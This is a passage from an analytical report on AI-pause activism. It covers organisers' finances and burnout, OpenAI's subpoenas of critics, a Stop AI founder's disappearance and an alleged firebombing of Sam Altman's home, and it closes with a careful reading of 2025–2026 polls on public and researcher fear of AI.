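Before the court told Kaufmyn to stay 20 yards from OpenAI, she and her fellow organisers had already begun demonstrating outside City Hall because, she said, legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies". She especially hopes to persuade Rafael Mandelman, the president of the city's Board of Supervisors, who once attended a party of hers.

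## Money, careers, mental strain and the threat of violence

Most organisers stay within the law, and the burdens they bear are lost pay, long hours and worry. Court records don't cover these, so the evidence is mostly what a few people have told reporters or written themselves.

### Working for little or nothing

Joep Meindertsma put his job as chief executive of a software firm on hold when he founded PauseAI. Maxime Fournes, who now leads the organisation, had spent about ten years working in deep learning, the technique behind modern AI. He then worked for PauseAI full-time for two years without pay, mostly building up its French chapter. Both men came from well-paid fields, which probably made it easier for them to go without a salary than it would be for someone with rent to pay and no savings.

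PauseAI ran on less than $600,000 between 2023 and mid-2026, according to da Rui and Fournes. That is about $200,000 a year, or roughly $13,000 a year for each of the 15 or so countries it works in. It relied heavily on unpaid work. Fournes worked unpaid for two years. If he could have earned $100,000 a year, a modest salary for someone with his experience, his work was worth a third of everything PauseAI spent.

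PauseAI has had a small paid team since its leadership changed in December 2025, which has made it more dependent on donors. It now needs $300,000 a year just to survive, more than it used to spend in total. In mid-2026 its leaders said the money would run out in October. PauseAI UK still marched in November, but a national chapter's march is weak evidence about the international organisation's finances. PauseAI's leaders want about $1 million a year, partly to hire a fundraiser so that it is "never again one grant away from closing". They describe only the French chapter as self-sustaining. It employs its own staff and has more than a hundred paying members, but ordinary membership fees from that many people wouldn't cover a salary, so it presumably has larger donors too.

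Fortune reports that PauseAI's largest single funder is the Future of Life Institute. Most of the money in AI safety goes elsewhere, and donors seldom explain in public why they turned a group down, though some likely reasons are easy to guess. Leicht warns that protesters' blunders will hurt any policy organisation with the same funders, which gives a donor to both a reason to drop the protesters. Da Rui and Fournes list "crowding out" among the ways PauseAI could fail, meaning that it might absorb money that would do more good with other groups. They say they would respond by scaling back, handing work to others or merging.

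Employers can put people off activism without forbidding it. Volunteers in fields such as law and risk management often tell da Rui and Fournes that speaking openly about AI could damage their reputations. Some new volunteers felt awkward discussing AI risk even with their own families. People inside AI companies can have much more to lose, as Daniel Kokotajlo did with $2 million in shares at stake, but they have skills that other employers want. A junior lawyer's career may suffer for longer if colleagues come to think of them as a crank.

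Research on an earlier movement gives some idea of how activism affects careers in the long term. In 1964 hundreds of mostly white students went to Mississippi to help Black people register to vote, in a campaign called Freedom Summer. About twenty years later, the sociologist Doug McAdam traced them and people who had been accepted but had not gone. Those who had gone tended to earn less and were less likely to be married. Because both groups had wanted to go, this is a much better comparison than one between the volunteers and the general public. However, many volunteers had chosen poorly paid work they believed in, so their lower pay was not purely a penalty. The volunteers also faced beatings and murder, which AI campaigners have not.

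### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI's lawyers sent subpoenas, legal orders to hand over documents, to at least seven non-profits that had criticised the company. Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over its plan to restructure as a more conventional business, and American law lets each side in a lawsuit demand evidence from outsiders. The recipients included the Future of Life Institute and Ekō, the group behind the million-signature petition.

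Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the youth organisation Encode, said a sheriff's deputy delivered OpenAI's subpoena to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. The company asked for his private messages about SB 53, a Californian AI safety bill that Encode was backing. Calvin accused OpenAI of using Musk's lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, and that the company wanted to know who was funding the groups that opposed its restructuring. Musk is a competitor, so it was reasonable to ask whether he was paying them. Kwon also said that using a deputy to deliver a subpoena was routine. Encode said it had no money from Musk. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said publicly that the affair didn't look good, and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

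Kwon's explanation accounts for the questions about Musk's money much better than for the request about SB 53, which had nothing to do with Musk's lawsuit. It is also less convincing for the Midas Project, a tiny watchdog that had filed nothing in the case. OpenAI asked the group about its funding and its contacts with journalists and former employees. Its founder said insurers later refused to cover the organisation because of the dispute.

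Demands like these are expensive for a small group, whatever OpenAI intended. A $50,000 legal bill would be trivial for OpenAI, but it would be a quarter of the money PauseAI typically had for a year. Volunteers may also be less willing to email a group if a company's lawyers might read the messages.

### Living with the belief

Phoebe Sorgen, who worked with Stop AI, had protested against nuclear weapons as a young woman and become deeply depressed when people were indifferent. She recognised something similar in Sam Kirchner, one of the group's founders. "It's very stressful to contemplate the end of our species," she said. Wynd Kaufmyn, who shared Kirchner's fears and went to jail over the blockade, said he "had the weight of the world on his shoulders". Kirchner often talked about the possibility that AI would kill his sister.

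This is similar to what researchers have found in studies of activist burnout. They define burnout as stress from activism that builds up until a person can no longer carry on with it. The education scholar Paul Gorski and his colleagues interviewed 17 American animal rights activists who had burned out, and Gorski separately interviewed 30 racial justice activists. Both groups blamed their burnout on the emotional weight of the cause and on conflict with other activists, which many found harder to bear than opposition from outside. Gorski and Cher Weixia Chen also described a "culture of martyrdom", in which activists treat looking after themselves as a betrayal of the people they are trying to help.

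AI campaigners who expect superintelligence within a few years are especially prone to this strain. Someone who thinks humanity has three years left may feel guilty about taking a weekend off, while an animal rights activist can take a month off and find the problem much as it was. AI campaigners also get little encouragement because they can't see the catastrophes they prevent, whereas animal campaigners can visit a rescued animal or see a supermarket stop selling eggs from caged hens.

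The movement has also had plenty of conflict. Holly Elmore says she threw Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter out of PauseAI, and Reichstadter left Stop AI in August 2025. Some disputes have been about important questions, such as whether to obey the law, but the groups are so small that a disagreement about strategy is usually also a quarrel between people who know each other well.

People who leave a movement can lose friends. Da Rui and Fournes cite McAdam's finding that friendships with other participants and earlier organising experience distinguished the people who went to Mississippi from those who withdrew more than strength of conviction did. PauseAI recruits through friendships for this reason, and it tries to give volunteers clearly limited jobs so that nobody feels responsible for the whole problem. PauseAI's German chapter makes sure local groups can survive if their leaders have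 to stop. This is sensible, because in PauseAI's early years chapters sometimes closed when one or two volunteers got busy or moved away.

Apart from those volunteers, there is almost no record of the people who left. Fournes wrote about his two unpaid years in a fundraising appeal, as someone who had stayed and still thought it was the right choice. A person who gave up after six months, exhausted or no longer convinced, has little reason to write about it, and reporters don't usually look for them. Gorski chose to interview people who had burned out, so his interviews can show how burnout happens but not how often. None of this evidence shows whether AI activists burn out more than others.

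### Sam Kirchner's disappearance

Kirchner was 27 and had publicly committed to nonviolence many times. In October 2025, Stop AI's members elected Matthew Hall as leader. Hall wanted a more hopeful message than Kirchner did, and thought this had made Kirchner feel "betrayed and scared".

On Sunday 16 November, Kirchner argued with other members at a planning meeting about the wording of messages for a demonstration. According to Hall and Kaufmyn, he grew so upset that the meeting fell apart, and he left saying he would go ahead on his own. Hall says Kirchner demanded access to the group's money that evening. Hall refused because he was worried about what Kirchner might buy, and he says Kirchner then punched him several times in the head. Kaufmyn did not see this, but she went with Hall to hospital, where doctors checked him for concussion. Hall later showed a reporter his discharge form.

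Kirchner was apologetic the next day but exasperated by the movement's slow progress. Hall remembers him saying, "The nonviolence ship has sailed for me." Members called the police, without result. In a public statement reproduced in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, Stop AI said it had expelled Kirchner and that Hall had feared he might get a weapon and use it against AI company employees.

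Kirchner then missed a court hearing over the February blockade. Members went to his flat in West Oakland and found it unlocked and empty. He had taken his bicycle but left his laptop and phone. The members called the police again and warned AI companies that he was missing and might be dangerous. According to Fortune, callers told police he had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and "murder people".

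Shortly before 4 am on Friday 21 November, Kirchner posted on X that he was no longer part of Stop AI. Later that day, OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside. It also told them to take off their badges when leaving the building and not to wear clothes with its logo, according to Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*.

No attack followed. Kaufmyn and Sorgen thought Kirchner was probably camping somewhere, and friends searched for him every day. He was still missing in July 2026. He has never given his own account of that week, and almost everything known about it comes from people he had fallen out with. Several of them were clearly fond of him. An adviser to the group wrote that he felt responsible for not having realised Kirchner might act this way.

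Stop AI's members put safety ahead of their reputation when they reported Kirchner, one of the group's founders, because doing so ensured that news coverage would link the group with a threat of murder. PauseAI publicly disavowed him, although he had not been a member of PauseAI for some time.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Prosecutors say that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco early on 10 April 2026, setting fire to an outside gate. Associated Press (2026) reports that less than an hour later he was at OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away, threatening to burn it down. He allegedly tried to smash the glass doors with a chair and told guards he wanted to kill everyone inside. Nobody was hurt.

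Moreno-Gama worked part-time at a pizzeria and studied at a community college. According to court filings, he warned in his writings of "impending extinction" from AI. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that prosecutors say he was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses. He pleaded not guilty in May to attempted murder and attempted arson. The state charges carry between 19 years and life in prison, and he also faces federal charges over the device and the damage.

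The prosecution and defence disagree about why he did it. In Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, District Attorney Brooke Jenkins described the attack as an attempt to kill Altman because of his work on AI. Moreno-Gama's public defender, Diamond Ward, says he was in acute psychosis, did not want to hurt anyone and had until then argued publicly for peaceful measures. At a July hearing, the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, but Ward said the defence was not asking for that yet. Both accounts could be true, since a psychotic person can still choose a target because of ideas he has read.

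Police also looked for a possible accomplice. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that a young woman had telephoned Moreno-Gama's hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. The call is a reason to find and question her, but on its own it is very weak evidence of a plot.

Moreno-Gama belonged to neither PauseAI nor Stop AI, but he had contact with both. He had joined PauseAI's Discord server about two years earlier, and in December 2025 he wrote there, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI said none of his messages explicitly called for violence. The December message could easily have meant lawful action, such as writing to Congress. He had also joined Stop AI's public forum, where he introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone answered with a firm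 yes, and he posted nothing more.

Elmore was on her way to Washington for PauseAI US's demonstration and meetings with Congress when Altman's house was attacked, and reporters were asking about it when she landed. Many journalists who had ignored the peaceful work of PauseAI US and Stop AI were now asking both groups about the crime. Elmore said her group had been "really smeared". The server belonged to the international organisation, and Moreno-Gama had taken no further steps to join PauseAI US. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's five co-leaders, said some members were now anxious about the association.

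### Whether talk of extinction invites violence

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher and long-standing critic of both groups, thinks the attack was predictable. She told Fortune that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious people looking for a purpose, even if nobody mentions violence. She cited a 2024 documentary in which Elmore urges activists to grasp how soon humanity might die out. Weiss-Blatt accepted that Elmore never advocates violence, but said Elmore was "raising the stakes about doom".

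City Journal took the argument further after Kirchner disappeared. It described him as a disaffected young man fixated on violence and said Stop AI's ideas gave that fixation a moral justification. If a few people are about to kill everyone on Earth, stopping them by force can look like self-defence. Protesters can't answer this criticism just by saying they oppose violence, because critics argue that a listener may believe the warning about extinction but ignore the commitment to nonviolence.

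A better answer is that violence wouldn't prevent extinction even if the premise were true. A company can replace a murdered chief executive within days, and its rivals would carry on. A treaty needs the support of governments and voters, and a killing would turn them against the whole cause, much as the 1968 riots seem to have cost the Democrats votes. Someone in a psychotic episode may not follow this reasoning, but for someone who is only desperate, it matters a great deal that people he trusts have already made the argument to him.

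Kirchner's case suggests that belief in extinction does not by itself explain a turn to violence. Kaufmyn and Hall shared the belief, and they called the police. By Hall's account, the difference that week was that Kirchner had stopped believing peaceful methods could work in time. If that is typical, the most dangerous message is that doom is close and nothing can be done about it. Groups that offer people a march, a letter or a meeting at least tell them that something can be done. Sizemore made this argument after the Altman attack, saying nonviolent organising mattered more than ever "to give people something other than violence to do".

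Mauro Lubrano of the University of Bath, who studies anti-technology extremism, partly supports her. He distinguishes groups that want to destroy technology from those that want to regulate or pause it, and thinks it is wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of the second kind. He cites the Luddites, English textile workers of the early nineteenth century who began breaking machines after nobody listened to their complaints. He advises engaging with groups that oppose AI, since ignoring them can breed resentment. The Luddites fit his argument, but they are only one case, and they were organised workers with a shared grievance, unlike a young man acting alone.

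Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert examined 119 people who had carried out or planned terrorism alone or nearly alone in the United States and Europe. They found that 64 per cent had told family or friends that they intended to do something of the kind. So an open group whose members talk to each other has a fair chance of hearing about a plan, but this helps prevent violence only if they are willing to report a friend. Even City Journal gave Stop AI credit for this, writing that the only thing missing for an assassination was a circle of supporters prepared to "look the other way".

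It would also be hard to remove the message by persuading protesters to tone it down, because Hinton and Hubinger say similar things about the odds, and Anthropic warned of existential risk in its own share-sale documents. Protesters still have some control over how they say it. "Everyone will die" gives a frightened listener much less to do than "there is a serious chance of this, and here is how to help prevent it".

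Two cases are too few to settle the question. Of the millions of people who have heard that AI might kill everyone, only a tiny fraction could have become violent because of it, but the same is true of most ideas that have inspired attacks. No one can count the people who might have done something terrible but joined a peaceful group instead.

### What the groups do about it

PauseAI's rules are the strictest. Its code of conduct, which every member signs, counts damage to property as violence. Fournes has described a typical protest as people standing in one place, perhaps with a message to speak. The organisation also promises to publicly disown anyone who advocates violence, and it plans for the possibility of an opponent staging an attack to discredit it. Da Rui and Fournes think they could undo the damage from being linked to violence if they acted fast, but that it would otherwise be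 catastrophic. Elmore says her group vets its volunteers and tightly controls its messages.

Stop AI allows civil disobedience, so it can't simply forbid members to break the law. It bans talk of violence on its forum. Its most useful safeguard in November 2025 was the ordinary requirement that someone else agree before Kirchner could get at the group's money. The group had one elected leader then and has five co-leaders now, which should make it harder for any one person to take over.

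These measures work best on members. Moreno-Gama was a reader who sometimes posted, and he was never vetted. The forum's firm answer kept talk of violence off the site, but it also ended the only conversation in which someone from Stop AI might have learned why he was asking. A moderator who gets a similar question could enforce the ban, write to the person privately, and call the police if the reply is alarming.

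## What polls find about fear of AI

Politicians deciding whether to act on AI care more about what the wider public thinks than about a march of a few hundred people. Several polls in September 2026 suggested that most people, at least in the United States, share the marchers' fears. But the results depend so much on how pollsters ask the question that two polls a year apart can seem to show a surge of fear when nobody has changed their mind.

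### Four polls in September 2026

All four polls came out after Jacob Coxon's resignation. The London firm Public First questioned 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, and the margin of error was 2.2 percentage points. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives most of that poll's results, and Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds the share who saw little or no risk. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) came out on 18 September, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 30 September. The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, and NORC published the results on 8 October. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that these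 adults came from a panel that NORC recruits by random sampling, and that the margin of error was 2.9 points.

| Poll | Question, in substance | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Politico | How big is the risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity? | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26%, very small or none 22% |
| CBS News | What should happen to AI development? | Most want to slow it but not stop it |
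| AP-NORC | How fast is AI developing in the United States? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
| Quinnipiac | How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival? | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so concerned 14%, not at all 11% |

Newspapers mostly added several answers together and reported the total. Politico's 63 per cent combines three answers, and the mildest was the most popular. Quinnipiac's 73 per cent is the 38 per cent who were very concerned about something that "could potentially" happen plus nearly as many who were somewhat concerned. Landymore's headline used the word "terrified", which is much stronger than any answer respondents could choose. In a spring survey of 1,099 adult citizens, YouGov (2026) let people pick every word that described how they felt about advances in AI, and 54 per cent chose "cautious", 47 per cent "concerned"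 and 38 per cent "skeptical".

AP-NORC's question wasn't about extinction, so someone who had never thought about killer machines could still say that AI is moving too fast. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, mentioned *The Terminator* to the Associated Press, but said his main concern was self-driving trucks taking jobs, including his own.

Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or AI agents doing it on their own. Fifty-two per cent chose humans and 33 per cent chose AI agents. People who fear misuse might support a pause, but they could also be satisfied by rules on who may use the models.

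### Why 53 then and 63 now is not a trend

In an October 2025 YouGov poll for Yahoo, 53 per cent of 1,770 American adults said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. In September 2026 Politico reported 63 per cent. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) cites both polls and concludes that in September "the belief rose on cue".

The same belief can put someone in Public First's 63 per cent but not in YouGov's 53 per cent, because YouGov asked how likely AI is to destroy humanity and Public First asked how big the risk is. Someone who puts the chance at 10 per cent should tell YouGov that it is unlikely, but could reasonably tell Public First that the risk is moderate or even significant. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, whose estimate of more than 10 per cent frightened many people in September, might also have had to answer "unlikely" to YouGov.

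The comparison also depends on which answers are added together. Without "moderate", Politico's figure is 37 per cent, and the comparison shows fear of AI falling by 16 points instead of rising by 10. Chance can't explain gaps that large, since two polls of this size using the same question would rarely differ by more than about three points. The questions differed, as did the polling companies and the people they recruit.

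Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a third poll, which ran between the other two, from 29 May to 3 June 2026. It found that 27 per cent of 3,008 registered voters thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Reading the three polls as a trend would require explaining why belief that AI will end humanity halved over the winter and more than doubled over the summer. Some of the difference probably comes from the wording, since "extinct" has only one meaning here, whereas people can say that AI will "destroy humanity" when they mean that it will ruin art, work or friendship.

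Answers about the speed of AI development are also hard to compare across polls. In an April survey for Politico, 44 per cent said AI was developing too quickly, according to Viral Trends Report's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026). AP-NORC's figure in September was 20 points higher. Some of the difference may be a real change in opinion, but AP-NORC used a different kind of sample, and nearly everyone in it chose one of three answers. A poll that makes it easy to say "don't know" will have lower percentages for the other answers.

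### Agreeing, and having no opinion

Many people agree with whatever statement a survey puts to them, particularly if they haven't thought about the subject. Researchers call this acquiescence bias. When the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people whether they agreed that military strength is the best way to ensure peace, 55 per cent did. When it offered diplomacy as the alternative, only 33 per cent chose military strength.

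The question "How likely is it that AI will destroy humanity?" has a fault similar to that of an agree-or-disagree question, because it describes one outcome and gives no alternative to weigh against it. According to Android Central, 60 per cent of people in the Yahoo survey also thought it likely that AI would help solve problems such as curing cancer and stopping climate change, and 63 per cent that humans would lose control of it. Since 53 per cent thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, at least 13 per cent must have said both that it would probably do so and that it would probably help solve such problems. AI could do both, but this overlap is also what one would expect if people were answering "likely" to each item without comparing it with the others.

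In a University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey of Americans, 49.5 per cent disagreed that it would be wrong to create AI regardless of the potential benefits, and 46.2 per cent rejected the statement that humanity should not have the power to create it. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements, can't explain these answers, so outright opposition to AI is probably no more common than they suggest. But enthusiasm is limited too, since only 35.6 per cent agreed that, given the potential benefits, it would be irresponsible not to create AI.

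Letting people say they have no opinion can change a poll result by as much as a dramatic news story. The Bullfinch Group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) asked whether AI could be used dangerously in the next few years, for instance to develop weapons or blackmail users. Sixty-three per cent said yes, 17 per cent said no and 20 per cent were unsure. Without the "unsure" option, 79 per cent would have said yes if the unsure respondents had divided in the same way as everyone else.

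About 15 per cent of respondents to Politico's poll gave none of the answers in the table. Excluding them raises the 63 per cent to 74, almost the same as the 73 per cent in Quinnipiac's poll, where only 2 per cent gave no answer. This may be a coincidence, since the two questions differ in other ways, but Quinnipiac's higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that the public had become more frightened in the two weeks between the polls.

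Offering a middle option has a similar effect. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives, and 53 per cent expected more harm. Gallup and Bentley University have asked a question about harm and good that includes a third answer, equal amounts of each. In 2025 more than half of Americans chose that answer, and only 31 per cent said more harm.

### Whether September changed anyone's mind

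Pollsters have to ask the same question in the same way more than once to find out whether opinion has changed. They do this in four American series.

| Series | What it counts | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Pew | More concerned than excited about AI | 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025, 52% in mid-2026 |
| YouGov | Concerned that AI could end the human race | 46% in April 2023, 43% in mid-2025 |
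| Gallup and Bentley | AI does more harm than good | 40% in 2023, 31% in 2024, 31% in 2025 |
| Quinnipiac | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% in April 2025, 53% in September 2026 |

Nearly all of the increase in concern that Pew recorded came between 2022 and 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared, and concern has stayed almost level since. SmarterArticles describes concern as "rising steadily", but it gives only the first and last of Pew's figures. PauseAI held its first protest in May 2023, so all the marches have taken place while concern was almost level. They may have kept concern from falling as people got used to chatbots, but Pew's figures provide no evidence that they raised it.

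Quinnipiac's series is the most useful for judging opinion in September, because the university also asked its question in March 2026 and describes the September result as little changed since then. Most of the rise from 44 per cent had therefore happened by the spring, before the summer's hacking incidents and Coxon's warning. This isn't conclusive, since someone can become more afraid of extinction without expecting chatbots to make daily life worse. But if the warnings had turned people against AI in general, the answers to this question should have shifted after March.

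The other series don't yet settle the matter. Pew's latest figure is from before September, and AP-NORC's 64 per cent is a starting point for future comparisons. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania asked about 1,300 adults its core questions on AI in February and March, and asked a similar number the same questions in June and July. If it asks them again, the result will be much better evidence than comparing Yahoo's poll with Politico's.

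People didn't feel better informed either, at least up to spring 2026. The share of Americans who told Quinnipiac University they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI was 47 per cent in April 2025 and 45 per cent in March 2026. These are people's own estimates, and someone who learns more about a difficult subject may realise how little they know. Still, the results offer little encouragement to a movement that hopes to inform the public.

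Blue Rose Research's polling on salience found that people did think about AI more in September. Together with Quinnipiac's result, this suggests that the insiders' warnings mostly reminded people of a worry they already had.

### Worried, but about other things first

Jain's poll is the best evidence on salience from before the surge because it measured belief and priority in the same people. It found that 27 per cent thought extinction likely, but only 6 per cent of voters put AI among their two most important issues. Twenty-five per cent thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two.

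About 2 per cent of voters both thought AI was likely to cause human extinction and treated it as a leading issue. That is roughly one in 14 of those who thought extinction likely, compared with about one in 18 of everyone else. The figures are rounded, so the real gap could be somewhat larger or not exist at all. Either way, expecting AI to end humanity made very little difference to whether a voter treated it as a leading issue.

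These voters may still care about AI, despite Jain's headline that they "don't care". They could choose only two issues, and someone who can't afford a doctor may sensibly choose health care and prices while also being afraid of AI. Others may think extinction is likely but centuries away, or that no politician can prevent it. In an Associated Press story carried by Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), Theusch said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Campaigners could change his mind about that without making him more afraid.

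SmarterArticles cites Gallup's March 2026 survey of national worries as further evidence that AI is not a prominent public concern. Health care came top, with 61 per cent worried a great deal, followed by the economy, inflation, the federal deficit and the distribution of income. But AI wasn't among the 16 subjects Gallup listed, so people couldn't choose it. Gallup's other regular question, which asks people to name the country's most important problem in their own words, is a fairer test. In the years up to 2025, answers about technology of any kind rarely exceeded 1 per cent.

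Fear of losing control ranks much higher when pollsters ask only about AI. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting American workers. Around half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. People can call everything on such a list important, so the ranking means more than the percentages. Adults rated jobs and human control as important about equally often, which gives some support to PauseAI's campaign that began with employment and then moved on to the risk of extinction.

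Even voters who care most about AI may not know which party to vote for. Labow reports that 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21 per cent the Republicans, and 39 per cent neither. In a Fox News (2026) poll of 1,001 registered voters in April, the Democrats led by 51 per cent to 46. Those figures add up to 97 per cent, so hardly anyone can have answered "neither". The Fox poll therefore shows which party people lean towards when pushed, but not how many trust neither. In an NBC News survey of 1,000 voters reported by The Washington Times (2026), most thought the drawbacks of AI outweighed the benefits, by 57 per cent to 34, and they didn't trust either party to deal with it adequately.

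A party could win votes by taking a clearly different position on AI from its rival. During the 2024 presidential campaign, Matt Levendusky of the Annenberg Public Policy Center said the public was waiting to see what politicians would do about AI, and that either party could benefit. Two years later the public was still waiting. Until the parties differ clearly on AI, even people who care a lot about it will have to vote on other issues.

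### Who is worried

Democrats are more worried than Republicans, but the gap is small for American politics. In Politico's poll, 70 per cent of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, against 60 per cent of Donald Trump's voters. The two groups were equally likely to call that outcome almost certain. When Annenberg asked in 2024 which candidate would handle AI regulation better, Democrats and Republicans were 65 points apart, the smallest gap on any issue it tested.

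Supporters of the two parties differ more about what to do. Politico found 58 per cent of Harris voters in favour of pausing development and 28 per cent in favour of continuing. Among Trump voters, 44 per cent favoured a pause and 40 per cent favoured continuing, at a time when Trump was dismissing the danger. AP-NORC found a wider gap on speed, with 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans saying AI was developing too fast. Public First was still interviewing for the Politico poll on the day Trump called the fear of AI a hoax, and AP-NORC's interviews took place about ten days later. But the polls asked different questions, and one about speed may always have divided the parties more, so the wider gap does not show that Trump polarised the issue in between.

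In AP-NORC's poll, adults under 30 were more worried about AI than those over 60. In Pew's mid-2026 survey, 55 per cent of under-30s were more concerned than excited, the first time a majority of them had said so. Their concern could easily be more about work than about survival, since they have their working lives ahead of them and many are looking for the entry-level jobs that AI might replace.

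Women have generally been more concerned about AI than men in Pew's surveys. In the Fox News poll, 60 per cent of women without a college degree had an unfavourable view of AI, close to the figures for Democrats (61 per cent) and independents (64 per cent). These groups are much larger and more varied than the academics and former AI company staff mentioned in reports of the marches, and most of their members have probably never met anyone from PauseAI.

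Using AI doesn't seem to reassure people. Quinnipiac University found in March 2026 that 27 per cent of Americans had never used AI tools, down from 33 per cent a year earlier. The share using them to analyse data had risen from 17 to 27 per cent, and the share using them to create images from 16 to 24 per cent. Yet 76 per cent trusted AI's answers only some of the time or hardly ever, almost the same share as a year earlier. In the Yahoo survey, 85 per cent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, but people can find a product useful and still worry about where the technology is going.

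### Outside the United States

British polls tend to find similar support for strict rules. In January 2025 YouGov questioned 2,344 British adults for ControlAI. Sixty per cent favoured outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans, and 87 per cent backed a law making developers prove their systems are safe before release. ControlAI chose the questions and wanted these answers, though YouGov used a normal sample. A survey by two British research institutes, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, which was not tied to a campaign, found that 72 per cent would be more comfortable with AI if laws governed it.

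Official surveys in the European Union have focused on work. A Eurobarometer published in early 2025 found that 62 per cent of people viewed robots and AI at work positively, while 84 per cent thought AI at work needed careful management. These views are compatible, and both fall far short of a demand to stop AI.

In 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI. In the typical country, 34 per cent were more concerned than excited. The United States had the highest share, at 50 per cent, about level with Italy, and South Korea had the lowest, at 16 per cent. American figures are therefore a poor guide to world opinion, although most of the polls that campaigners quote are American.

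The survey didn't cover China, where people appear far more optimistic. In 2024 the polling company Ipsos found that 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. The true gap is probably smaller, because online samples in China lean towards educated city-dwellers and some people may not want to criticise a technology their government is promoting. A group led by the Beijing scientist Yi Zeng surveyed a non-representative sample of 566 people in China about the six-month pause proposed in the open letter of March 2023. Roughly a quarter supported the pause, but more than nine in ten wanted a safety and ethics framework for large models.

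Pew found that 89 per cent of respondents in India trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, the highest share in the survey. People with that much confidence in their government have less reason to protest. No Indian or Chinese poll on extinction is comparable with Politico's, which is a serious gap for a movement that wants a treaty among all the major powers.

### What AI researchers want

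Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That group could include both someone who wants six more months of testing and someone who wants a permanent ban. Quinnipiac found that 77 per cent of the public favoured one or the other. Researchers and the public seem to lean the same way, with the public perhaps leaning further.

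Earlier surveys found less support among researchers for slowing down. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. About 35 per cent said they would be most optimistic about the future if AI progressed more slowly over the next five years, and 38 per cent if it progressed faster. In the summer of 2024 a team at University College London surveyed 4,260 researchers. About four in ten opposed developing AI as fast as possible and 29 per cent were in favour, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). Support for slowing down may well have grown by the time of the 2026 survey, given how far the technology advanced in those years. But the three surveys, like the public polls, used different questions and sampled different groups, so their results alone can't confirm a change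 in opinion.

Wording also affects researchers' estimates of extinction risk. The 2023 survey asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The survey asked other researchers how likely this was to happen specifically because humans couldn't control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10 per cent. A narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so even experts' estimates depend partly on what the question brings to mind.

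Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the survey may have been biased towards an alarmist view. Only about 15 per cent of the people invited took part, and those who think about catastrophe may have been keener to answer. The survey's lead author replied to criticism of this kind in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, saying that her team had kept the invitation vague about the contents. This should have reduced the problem, because people can't choose to take part because of a topic they don't know about.

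The London team asked the researchers it surveyed an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes from the replies that existential risk isn't most researchers' main worry. This is compatible with the 5 per cent median. A researcher can think there is a one in twenty chance of extinction and still spend more time worrying about misinformation, just as the voters in Jain's poll put other issues first.

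*Views on AI Existential Risk* surveyed the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard before it started. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was about 50 per cent, ten times the 2023 researchers' estimate. The question was slightly different and two years had passed, but most of the gap surely comes from who chose to attend. An organiser who judges public opinion by such an audience will badly overestimate how alarmed other people are.

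### A pause, a ban and a treaty

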